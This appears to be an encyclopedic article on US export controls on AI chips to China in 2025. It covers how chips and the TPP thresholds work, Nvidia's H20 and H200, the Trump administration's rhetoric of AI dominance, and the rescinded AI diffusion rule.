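# US AI chip sales to China and the policy of AI dominance, 2025–2026

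## AI chips and the export rules in force in January 2025

The United States restricts the sale to China of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. President Joe Biden's administration imposed the first broad restrictions in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Donald Trump's administration, which took office on January 20, 2025, has said that leadership in AI will decide national power. It has let Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, sell China a weakened model, the H20, and later a much stronger one, the H200. Whether these sales are consistent with the policy of AI dominance depends largely on what each chip can do and how much computing capacity China could build without it.

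### What an AI chip does

An AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Using the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results, billions of times. An AI chip performs huge numbers of these calculations at once. Most such chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first built for video games. The processing power they supply is usually called compute.

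Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model from data. The chips run examples through the model, measure its errors, adjust the model's weights to reduce them, and repeat. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers.

No single chip can train a large model in a useful time. Take a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of that year, peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years and ten thousand would need twelve days. A large installation might sustain only about 40 percent of peak speed, which would stretch the twelve days to about a month. Developers therefore wire chips together into clusters. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) counts 150,000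 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer units in the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI in June 2025. The chips in a cluster have to share their corrections to the model's weights after every round of training, so training time also depends on the speed of the links between them.

Inference, by contrast, is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, doing very little arithmetic on each. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. The H200 moves 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can read that model about 68 times a second, which limits a single user to about 68 tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic. When the chip serves many users together, it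 does more arithmetic for each read, so arithmetic speed can matter again.

Nvidia's H100 and H200 show how much memory affects performance. The two chips have the same processor and arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory. Nvidia rates the H200 as 1.9 times as fast at inference on Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Khan and colleagues explain that this model nearly fills the H100's memory, leaving little room to handle several users' requests at once. They add that arithmetic speed usually limits training.

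### Total processing performance

The US export rules measure a chip mainly by its arithmetic. Their yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps a second, and the bit length is that of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 follows an industry habit of counting each multiply-and-add as two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds already include it, so in practice TPP is the advertised operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length.

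Nvidia's headline speeds for recent chips can't be used directly to calculate TPP, because they assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the model's weights, and the rule counts only speeds without it. Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, which is about 989 trillion without it. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit figures give the same TPP, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of just under 2,400.

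| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Export to China in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | No licence needed for ordinary commercial buyers |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

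The H100 and H200 figures come from Nvidia's specifications, including its H100 datasheet. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200. Its figures are one-eighth of those Nvidia gives for an eight-chip machine, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists the same values for a single chip. The H20 figures come from a weaker source, a trade summary by Architects' Tech Alliance titled *Analysis of Nvidia's China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, but they fit the legal limits that Nvidia was designing for.

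The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, and the B200 has fifteen times. The H200 has only a fifth more memory bandwidth than the H20, which has more than the H100. On the 70-gigabyte model above, an H20 can generate at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 48 for an H100. The H20's low TPP makes it a poor training chip, but its high memory bandwidth makes it a good inference chip.

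Limiting the performance of each chip also does not firmly cap the total computing power a buyer can assemble. Seven H20s can do roughly as much arithmetic as one H200, but they cost more, draw more power and need more links to join them in a cluster. Khan and colleagues therefore compare chips by performance per dollar across a whole cluster, and treat speed per chip as secondary where the networking is similar.

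### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to ship a chip abroad first finds the chip's entry on BIS's list of controlled goods. The entry and the destination determine whether the shipment needs a licence. If it does, the company applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and approves the application (often with conditions), refuses it or sends it back.

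The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges the application on its merits. When the controls began, Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters how BIS would apply these standards. Factories in China belonging to American or allied companies would get case-by-case review. Everyone else would face the presumption of denial, with BIS weighing the possible non-commercial uses of the goods, the risk of diversion to the military, and whether the buyer could get the same thing from a foreign supplier. (Diversion means moving legally exported goods to a buyer or country that the rules forbid.) The presumption of denial still applied to advanced chips going to China in January 2025.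 BIS could approve a sale without any change in the law, because the presumption guided its discretion and did not ban sales.

Under BIS's foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with certain US technology or equipment needs the same licence as one shipped from the United States. Without this rule, the controls would not cover most AI chips, because factories in Taiwan make them.

BIS can also act on individual companies. In 2022, weeks before BIS published any general rule, Nvidia and AMD disclosed that they had received letters requiring licences for their best chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. After a sale, BIS officials may ask to inspect the buyer's premises. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), if the host government stalls the inspection for 60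 days, BIS puts the buyer on a list of unverified companies. A further 60-day process can then move the buyer to the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that need special licences.

### What the controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its citizens. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said in the bureau's announcement that the aim was to "prevent sensitive technologies with military applications from being acquired" by China's military, intelligence and security services.

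Citing Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, Kendler said the United States could no longer settle for a relative advantage in advanced logic and memory chips and must "instead seek to maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Keeping chips from the Chinese military and keeping the largest possible lead over China are different aims, and later disputes depend on which one a person has in mind. Selling chips to a Chinese shopping website is compatible with the first aim if the chips stay there, but conflicts with the second if the sale adds to China's computing power. BIS linked the two aims by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state works to remove the barriers between civilian and military research. If a seller cannot tell which laboratory will end up with a chip, the safe course is to refuse civilian buyers as well. By October 2023 BIS had also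 made AI models central to its case, warning that large general-purpose models could improve the design of weapons and that using the chips to build them would "further China's goals of surpassing the military capability of the United States".

A member of Congress passed on to BIS a constituent's warning that the controls would shut out American products and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace them. In the 2023 document that tightened the chip limits, BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep them as focused as possible.

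### Two sets of limits and three Nvidia chips

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its processing performance had to reach 4,800 on the measure that BIS later renamed TPP, which is equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a criterion that singled out chips suited to large clusters. Nvidia's A100 was restricted because it met both thresholds, with a TPP of about 5,000 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

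Nvidia sold China versions of its chips with slower links but the same arithmetic speed. The first was the A800, an A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. The second was the H800, an H100 with its links slowed in the same way. The H800 had more than three times the threshold TPP but was legal, because the rule restricted only chips that met both the TPP and link-speed thresholds. Slower links made a training cluster somewhat less efficient, but slower arithmetic would have reduced its performance far more.

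In October 2023 BIS closed that route. It had learned, BIS wrote, that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It dropped the test of link speed, so that a TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a data-centre chip under control. To stop buyers from stacking up many small chips in place of a few big ones, it added a second measure, performance density, which divides TPP by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The new limits had two tiers:

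- The upper tier took in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier took in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could ship these to China without a licence after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for any objection.

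Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below both thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered a chip with that TPP. Patel, Nishball and Xie published the specifications in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), less than a month after the new rule appeared, and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". They also reported that one of the new China chips was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at language-model inference. The bandwidth figures in the table suggest that this chip was the H20 and that the gap was about that size.

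Nvidia could do this because the rule did not count the finished chip's memory (the 2026 licensing thresholds would count memory bandwidth as well as TPP). BIS had written its limits around training, and for training the H20 was a large step down. But inference had become more important. From late 2024, developers were getting better answers from models by having them work longer on each question, which uses more compute at inference, so a rule aimed at training left more uncovered in January 2025 than when BIS drafted it.

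The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to some 40 more countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. It did not settle how to treat remote access, in which customers rent chips in a data centre elsewhere without possessing them, but BIS asked for comments on what it should require of cloud providers. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) made corrections but left the TPP and density limits unchanged. Those limits were still in force when Trump took office. By then BIS had also added the AI diffusion rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), which set worldwide tiers and quotas that exporters did not yet have to follow.

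### Who could make the chips

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the H100, H200 and Blackwell chips on its 4-nanometre class of process. The number is a generation label, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, and the H200 has six stacks of a newer kind. In January 2025, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made almost all HBM.

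China was short of both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because of the controls. The October 2022 rules restricted equipment for Chinese factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or advanced memory. The most advanced processors need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government had not let it ship any to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reached 7 nanometres with older machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also began requiring licences for exports of HBM to China, which Chinese firms could not yet make in volume at a competitive standard.

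China had its own AI chips. SMIC was making the Ascend 910B for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Patel and colleagues placed its performance between that of the A100 and the H100, and several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it. Its successor, the 910C, went into volume production during 2025. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Khan and colleagues' report, says the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the 910C, and that Huawei's software is more prone to failure, especially in large clusters.

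The difference in quantity was far wider. Khan and colleagues estimate that China's output of AI chips would be between 1 and 4 percent of American output in 2025, counting chips that TSMC makes for American designers as American. They give the estimate in a report opposing H200 sales to China, and they assume that the United States and its allies keep the controls on chipmaking tools in place. Even if the true share were several times higher, Chinese factories could not have come close to replacing what Nvidia could supply.

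## AI dominance as stated policy, January to July 2025

Biden's officials had wanted as large a lead as possible over China in advanced chips. Three days after taking office, Trump announced a broader aim in an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote economic competitiveness, national security and human flourishing. The order defines "artificial intelligence" but not "dominance", and it does not mention chips, exports or China. Trump told officials to undo any actions under Biden's 2023 order on AI safety that stood in the way of dominance, and he gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it.

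Vice President JD Vance discussed chips at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he told the governments there that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that the United States wanted to be their "partner of choice". He called computing power "integral to advancing AI technology" and said the United States would protect its advantage by building the most powerful AI systems at home, on American-designed and American-made chips. Making the chips in America was still an ambition, since Nvidia's best chips came from Taiwan. He also promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", and warned against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, giving surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples. He did not name China in that passage,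 but Chinese companies were leading suppliers of both.

### The Action Plan and the export order

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race". Three of Trump's advisers signed it: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. The plan opens with a statement by Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In their introduction, the advisers wrote that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They later wrote that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". These are different measures of dominance, since a country could supply most of the world's AI products while a rival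 owned the most capable system.

Much of the plan concerns domestic matters such as deregulation, data centres and electricity. Its third part, reproduced in full in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), deals with chips and foreign countries. In it the White House proposed to sell every layer of American AI, from chips and models to applications and technical standards, to any country that would join an AI alliance led by the United States. It argued that countries that could not buy American technology would turn to America's rivals, and that allies might come to depend on an adversary's products.

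A few paragraphs further on, the White House turned to keeping chips away from adversaries. It called advanced compute "essential to the AI era" because it makes possible both economic growth and "novel military capabilities". "Denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" was therefore a matter of national security. The recommendations that follow are mostly about enforcement:

- Explore location verification, features that let a seller or regulator check where a chip is, to make sure that advanced chips are not in "countries of concern".
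- Have the Commerce Department work with intelligence agencies to find where smugglers are diverting chips, and inspect more buyers in risky countries, especially those where BIS has no officer.
- Control the parts of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restricted the main machines, but many of the components remained free to ship.
- Press allies to adopt the same controls and not to "backfill", which means selling China what American companies may not. If they did so anyway, Washington should use the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against them.

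The chipmaking proposals are directly relevant to the later sales because they would prolong China's chip shortage. Officials would have had little reason to make such proposals if they expected Chinese factories to catch up soon whatever Washington did.

On the same day Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), which created a programme to carry out the export half of the plan. He wrote that the United States must lead in frontier AI and that American technology must be "adopted worldwide". Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries or regions. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and the government would support the winners with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. Every package had to comply with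 US export controls, so the order did not allow sales of chips that BIS would refuse to license.

Neither text extends the export drive to China. Trump did not name China in the order, which he said was meant to strengthen ties with allies and reduce foreign dependence on adversaries' technology. In the plan, the White House named China when it asked for Chinese models to be tested for censorship and party talking points. On chips, it referred to "adversaries" and "countries of concern", which presumably include China, the only country that Sacks thought could compete with the United States in AI. Under both texts as written, the United States would sell to countries that side with it and withhold advanced compute from China.

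The White House's AI Action Plan gave no threshold for what counts as "advanced", which leaves room for argument. Nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia had announced that it expected licences to resume selling the H20 in China. An official could reconcile those sales with the plan by arguing that the H20 was no longer advanced. That is reasonable judging by arithmetic speed but doubtful for inference, because the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, which BIS still did not allow China to buy. The same argument would be much harder to make for the H200, which is far faster than the H20.

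Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, commented on the plan line by line in *America's AI Action Plan* (CNAS, 2025). Janet Egan saw a shift from restricting American technology to promoting it, which Trump had foreshadowed with large AI deals in the Gulf states. Geoffrey Gertz wrote that after the H20 reversal many allies were asking what the US strategy on chip controls was, which made it an awkward time to ask them for stricter controls of their own. Vivek Chilukuri wrote that Washington's call for "dominance" would not reassure friendly governments already nervous about depending on American cloud companies.

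### A lead in capability or a share of the market

Officials used "dominance" and "winning" in two senses. In the capability sense, the United States dominates if it has the best AI systems and far more compute than China. In the market-share sense, it dominates if most of the world runs on American chips, models and software. The two aims are compatible in most countries. Selling a chip to a French hospital increases America's market share without helping China, but selling one to a Chinese AI company may also narrow the American lead.

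Sacks, a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, used both readings of dominance in a speech on June 10, 2025. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* quotes him as saying that losing the race "would alter the balance of power in the world in a very unfavorable way". He wanted the United States to have the most compute and "a large compute differential" over China, without advanced chips "going to our global adversaries". But he also said that the government had to "care about market share", and that if American technology made up 80 percent of global compute in five years, "that means that we won".

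An 80 percent share depends on who designed the chips, while a compute differential depends on who uses them. An example with invented numbers that leaves out the rest of the world shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose the United States runs 60 units of compute on American chips, China runs 20 on Chinese chips, and Nvidia then sells China another 20 units.

| Case | Compute in the US | Compute in China | American chips' share of the total | US lead |
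|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 60 | 20 (all Chinese) | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Sales add to China's total | 60 | 40 (half American) | 80% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Sales replace Chinese chips | 60 | 20 (all American) | 100% | 3 to 1 |
| Sales come out of US buyers' supply | 40 | 40 (half American) | 75% | None |

When the sales add to China's total, American technology reaches Sacks's 80 percent market share and the US lead halves. When they replace Chinese chips one for one, market share rises without shrinking the lead. In the last row, Nvidia cannot raise its output and fills Chinese orders with chips that American companies would have bought, so the lead disappears and market share does not rise.

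Sacks applied the market-share reading to China on July 15, the day after Nvidia's announcement. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025) reports that he told an audience in Pittsburgh that an 80 percent share for American companies would mean "we won", while 80 percent for Huawei would mean "we did something very, very wrong". Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that he defended the H20 sales in an interview later that day, arguing that they would blunt Huawei's efforts to win more of the world market.

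Sacks had not given up the capability reading. He also told CNBC on July 15 that the United States should keep its best and latest chips from China, and he called the H20 "deprecated" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). His position was therefore to protect the US lead by withholding the newest chips and to compete for market share by selling older ones. That is coherent as long as the older chips add little to what China can do. How much they add depends on how many China buys as well as on how good each one is.

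Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the dependence argument on CNBC the same day. He wanted to sell Chinese developers America's "fourth best" chip so that they would get "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). Asked in September what winning the AI race meant, Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, answered that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported his answer and noted that nobody had an easy way to calculate market share. Krishnan regarded the spread of American technology as a matter of national security as well as business.

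Critics of the H20 sales took AI dominance to mean a lead in capability and judged the administration by that standard. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, wrote to Lutnick on July 29 that the decision to allow the sales undercut "American AI dominance". She argued that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the two countries' militaries (Slotkin, 2025).

In an August letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) tried to satisfy both readings. It suggested selling China only chips slightly better than the best that Chinese factories could make in quantity, and capping China's total compute at 10 percent of America's. Chinese developers would keep buying American chips because they were better, and the cap would protect America's lead by limiting how much compute China could build up by buying many modest chips.

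### Four premises

A convenient name for the position in these texts and speeches is the AI dominance doctrine: the United States must lead the world in AI because AI decides economic and military power. The doctrine alone does not rule out selling chips to China. The conflict arises from four premises taken together:

1. AI decides national power.
2. AI depends on compute.
3. China lacks compute it cannot make itself.
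4. US sales add to China's total.

Suppose all four are true. A shipment of American chips then gives China compute that its own factories could not have supplied. China can use it to train better models and run more copies of them, which increases its national power. Because power between rivals is relative, the sale weakens the United States unless the United States gains at least as much power in return.

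The administration publicly committed itself to the claim that AI decides national power. Sacks spoke of the balance of power, and in the export order Trump called AI a technology that "will define the future" of growth, security and competitiveness. Trump was more cautious in his opening statement to the Action Plan, where he wrote that new technologies have the "potential" to reshape the balance of power. If AI is one large source of power among several, the argument against selling chips to China still holds, but each sale does less harm and a smaller gain elsewhere could offset it.

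Officials were equally clear that AI depends on computing power, which Vance called integral and the White House called essential. Sacks wanted a large American surplus of it.

When the White House called for denying adversaries compute, it assumed that China had a shortage and that American sales would relieve it, though the July texts do not state either outright. Withholding chips denies a buyer compute only if the buyer cannot get equally good chips at home and ends up with less compute in total. Lutnick also assumed a shortage when he said that the United States wanted to stay a step ahead of what the Chinese could build "so they keep buying our chips".

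There was strong evidence that China was short of chips in 2025, including Khan and colleagues' very low estimate of its chip output. Sacks added to this evidence in his June speech, saying that China had doubled its electricity grid in a decade while the American grid had stayed about flat. A country with ample electricity and too few chips can put each imported chip to work quickly.

### How a government could believe the doctrine and still sell

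An official who is sure that AI decides national power can reject one of the other premises. The hardest to reject is that AI depends on compute. Someone might argue that talent, clever algorithms or fast adoption matter more, and the Action Plan offers some support for this view. It says the bottleneck in AI today is slow adoption by large organisations more than a lack of models or tools. But a hospital or an army that adopts AI has to run it all day, which takes inference chips. Compute therefore still matters, although the point about adoption weakens the case for guarding training chips in particular. It also makes the sale of the H20, a good inference chip, look more significant.

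Officials can also deny that China is short of chips, either because they think Huawei is close to meeting Chinese demand or because they think Chinese companies can get what they need through smuggling or remote access. If so, a sale would change little except who gets paid. This view is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's hope of keeping Chinese developers "addicted", since customers with a good domestic alternative can leave. An official who holds both views has to believe that Chinese chips are nearly good enough to end the shortage but still bad enough that developers prefer American ones.

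Someone could also accept the shortage but deny that sales add to China's total, as in the third row of the table. Chinese companies might buy each American chip in place of a Chinese one, or the loss of customers might slow Huawei's growth enough to leave China with less compute in the long run. Both possibilities depend on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of orders or short of production capacity. If they can already sell every chip they can make, American chips don't displace any of theirs, and the total rises.

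Dominance can also be defined as market share, in which case sales to China serve the stated goal directly. But if the four premises are true, China still gains AI capability from each shipment. To defend the sales, an official who cares about national power must also argue that a large share of the Chinese market gives the United States leverage, income or control over standards worth more than the capability China gains.

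Finally, a government can accept all four premises and want something else more. For example, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th-best AI chip* (2025), Lutnick linked the renewed H20 sales on July 15 to a deal over rare-earth magnets. China makes most of these magnets, which are used in electric motors and many weapons. If a lack of magnets would stop American factories within weeks, an official could think that AI will decide national power over the next decade and still trade some chips to keep the factories open. Slotkin suspected another motive, that the administration was selling out security "to pad one company's bottom line". An official with that motive could also believe that AI decides national power but care more about Nvidia's revenue.

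A chip sale therefore does not prove that officials disbelieve their own claims about AI. The four premises imply that selling has a drawback. Selling anyway shows at most that the government rejects one or more of them or gives something else more weight, and the sale alone does not show which. Officials also disagree with one another. A licence can be a bargain between an adviser who wants market share, a secretary who wants magnets and a president who wants a trade deal, without any of them having changed his mind about AI. Strong claims about AI are also weak evidence that officials believe them, because talk of a race helps an administration that wants to cut regulation and build power stations.

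Later conduct is better evidence of officials' reasons for the sale, because each explanation leads to different behaviour. Officials who want market share should lose interest in selling if China rejects the chips, as Sacks said in December 2025 that it was doing with the H200 (Bloomberg, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). Officials who are trading chips for minerals should tie the licences to mineral deliveries and stop selling if the deliveries stop. Those who think that American chips merely displace Chinese ones should want to know how many chips China makes and buys, and those who count on a large compute lead should want a limit on total sales to China. If the same officials switch explanations whenever one becomes hard to defend, it is harder to believe that any of the explanations was the reason for the sale.

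## The AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal in May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two months before the White House published its Action Plan, the Trump administration scrapped the AI diffusion rule, Biden's system for deciding how many American AI chips each country could buy. BIS had released the rule on January 13, a week before Biden left office, and published it in the Federal Register two days later. According to the copy of the notice in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule took effect at once, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15.

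The rule changed little for China, which already faced a presumption of denial for advanced chips. It targeted chip sales to the rest of the world and the risk that Chinese users would gain access to those chips.

### Three groups of countries

BIS began by requiring a licence to send the strongest data-centre chips, those in the upper tier of its 2023 limits, to any country at all. It then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for different countries. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sorts them into three groups:

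- Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could buy as many chips as they liked for use there, once they had certified that they would not pass them on without permission. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, stayed under the presumption of denial, as did Macau. So did companies headquartered in any of them, wherever they operated.
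- Every other country got a quota. This middle group took in India, the Gulf states and, as Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) points out, almost two dozen members of NATO.

BIS set the quota in TPP, so that it would apply to any mix of chips. Each middle-group country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million under licence from 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval up to that total and refuse everything beyond it. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota came to

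790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

A country that bought the faster B200 would have reached the limit at about 21,900 chips. Fifty thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could complete a training run on the scale of 2023's largest models in about six days. But xAI's Colossus cluster had more than four times as many chips by June 2025.

### Ways around the quota

Small orders were one of three kinds of purchase that did not count towards a country's quota. A single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were smaller than this, especially those from universities and hospitals.

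The other two routes were for trusted data-centre operators. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, which let it build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. It could place no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 percent in total outside the allied group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company from a middle-group country could apply for "national" status, with its own allowance that grew every quarter.

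| Route into a middle-group country | Limit (TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if its government signs an agreement with Washington | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National operator, per company, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

Poland, a NATO member in the middle group, is an example of how the routes could be combined. Suppose ten Polish universities order 500 H100s each, and an American cloud company owning the equivalent of a million H100s puts the maximum 7 percent of that capacity in Poland. With the basic quota, the country could then have about 125,000 H100s by 2027. If the Polish government also signed an agreement and one Polish company won national status, the total would be nearly 500,000. The limit of 50,000 chips per country cited in most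 accounts of the rule therefore applied to countries and companies that accepted none of the US conditions.

Those demanding conditions required operators to meet the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, remove any dependence on advanced Chinese chips, and report twice a year where their own chips were. A national applicant also had to explain how it would prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

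### The first control on model weights

BIS also restricted the export of some AI models' weights. Anyone who steals or buys a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training. Under a new classification, 4E091, companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with private weights) to any country. Companies headquartered in the allied group could have stored them abroad in secure facilities, but BIS would have presumed denial for licence applications from almost everyone else.

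No model that existed in January 2025 was large enough to fall under the control, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The rule also exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. If a developer released an open model, BIS would stop controlling closed models that took less computation to train than was needed to match it. Restricting those closed models would achieve little when an equally good one was freely available. Foreign customers could still use a controlled model over the internet, since that does not give them the weights.

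### What the rule was meant to do

Biden's officials wanted the largest training sites to stay in the United States and allied countries. In the White House fact sheet, they warned against offshoring AI, and they designed the limits on trusted operators to prevent it. An American company could serve customers in India from Indian data centres, but it could not move most of its chips to whichever country offered the cheapest electricity.

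US officials also wanted to close China's indirect routes to American chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they feared that Chinese institutions were renting chips from overseas cloud companies or setting up shell companies to build data centres in countries that could still import the chips. The 2023 controls had dealt with part of this by requiring licences for exports to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. G42, an Emirati technology company, got its Nvidia chips only after it had sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and taken Microsoft as a partner. That deal took months, and the diffusion rule was supposed to offer similar terms to everyone in advance.

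The plan could work only if other governments could not get comparable chips from China, since otherwise they would not accept American inspections and security standards. Biden's officials were confident that China could not supply those governments, because it did not have enough chips for itself. Like Trump's later plan, Biden's aimed for both a lead in capability and a large market share, and the fact sheet said that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

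### The announcement of May 13

According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Commerce Department dropped the rule because it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. BIS said a replacement would follow but, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* notes, gave no timetable and did not say what the new rule would contain.

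Neither reason concerned chip sales to China. The law firm Steptoe told its clients that the controls from before the diffusion rule, including those on China, were unaffected. The withdrawal changed the requirements for third countries. Under the rule, a Malaysian company ordering 10,000 H100s would have needed a licence, and its order would have used up a fifth of Malaysia's quota. After May 13, it would have needed no licence and faced no quota. Buyers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia still needed licences under the 2023 controls, but were no longer subject to a published limit.

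### Guidance on Huawei, diversion and Chinese users

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, one of which concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. American export law forbids anyone to buy, sell or use goods that they know were involved in an export violation. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS would now presume that this ban applied to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, because Huawei had probably used American software or equipment to produce them without the necessary licences. Steptoe warned that a company anywhere in the world could face penalties for using the chips.

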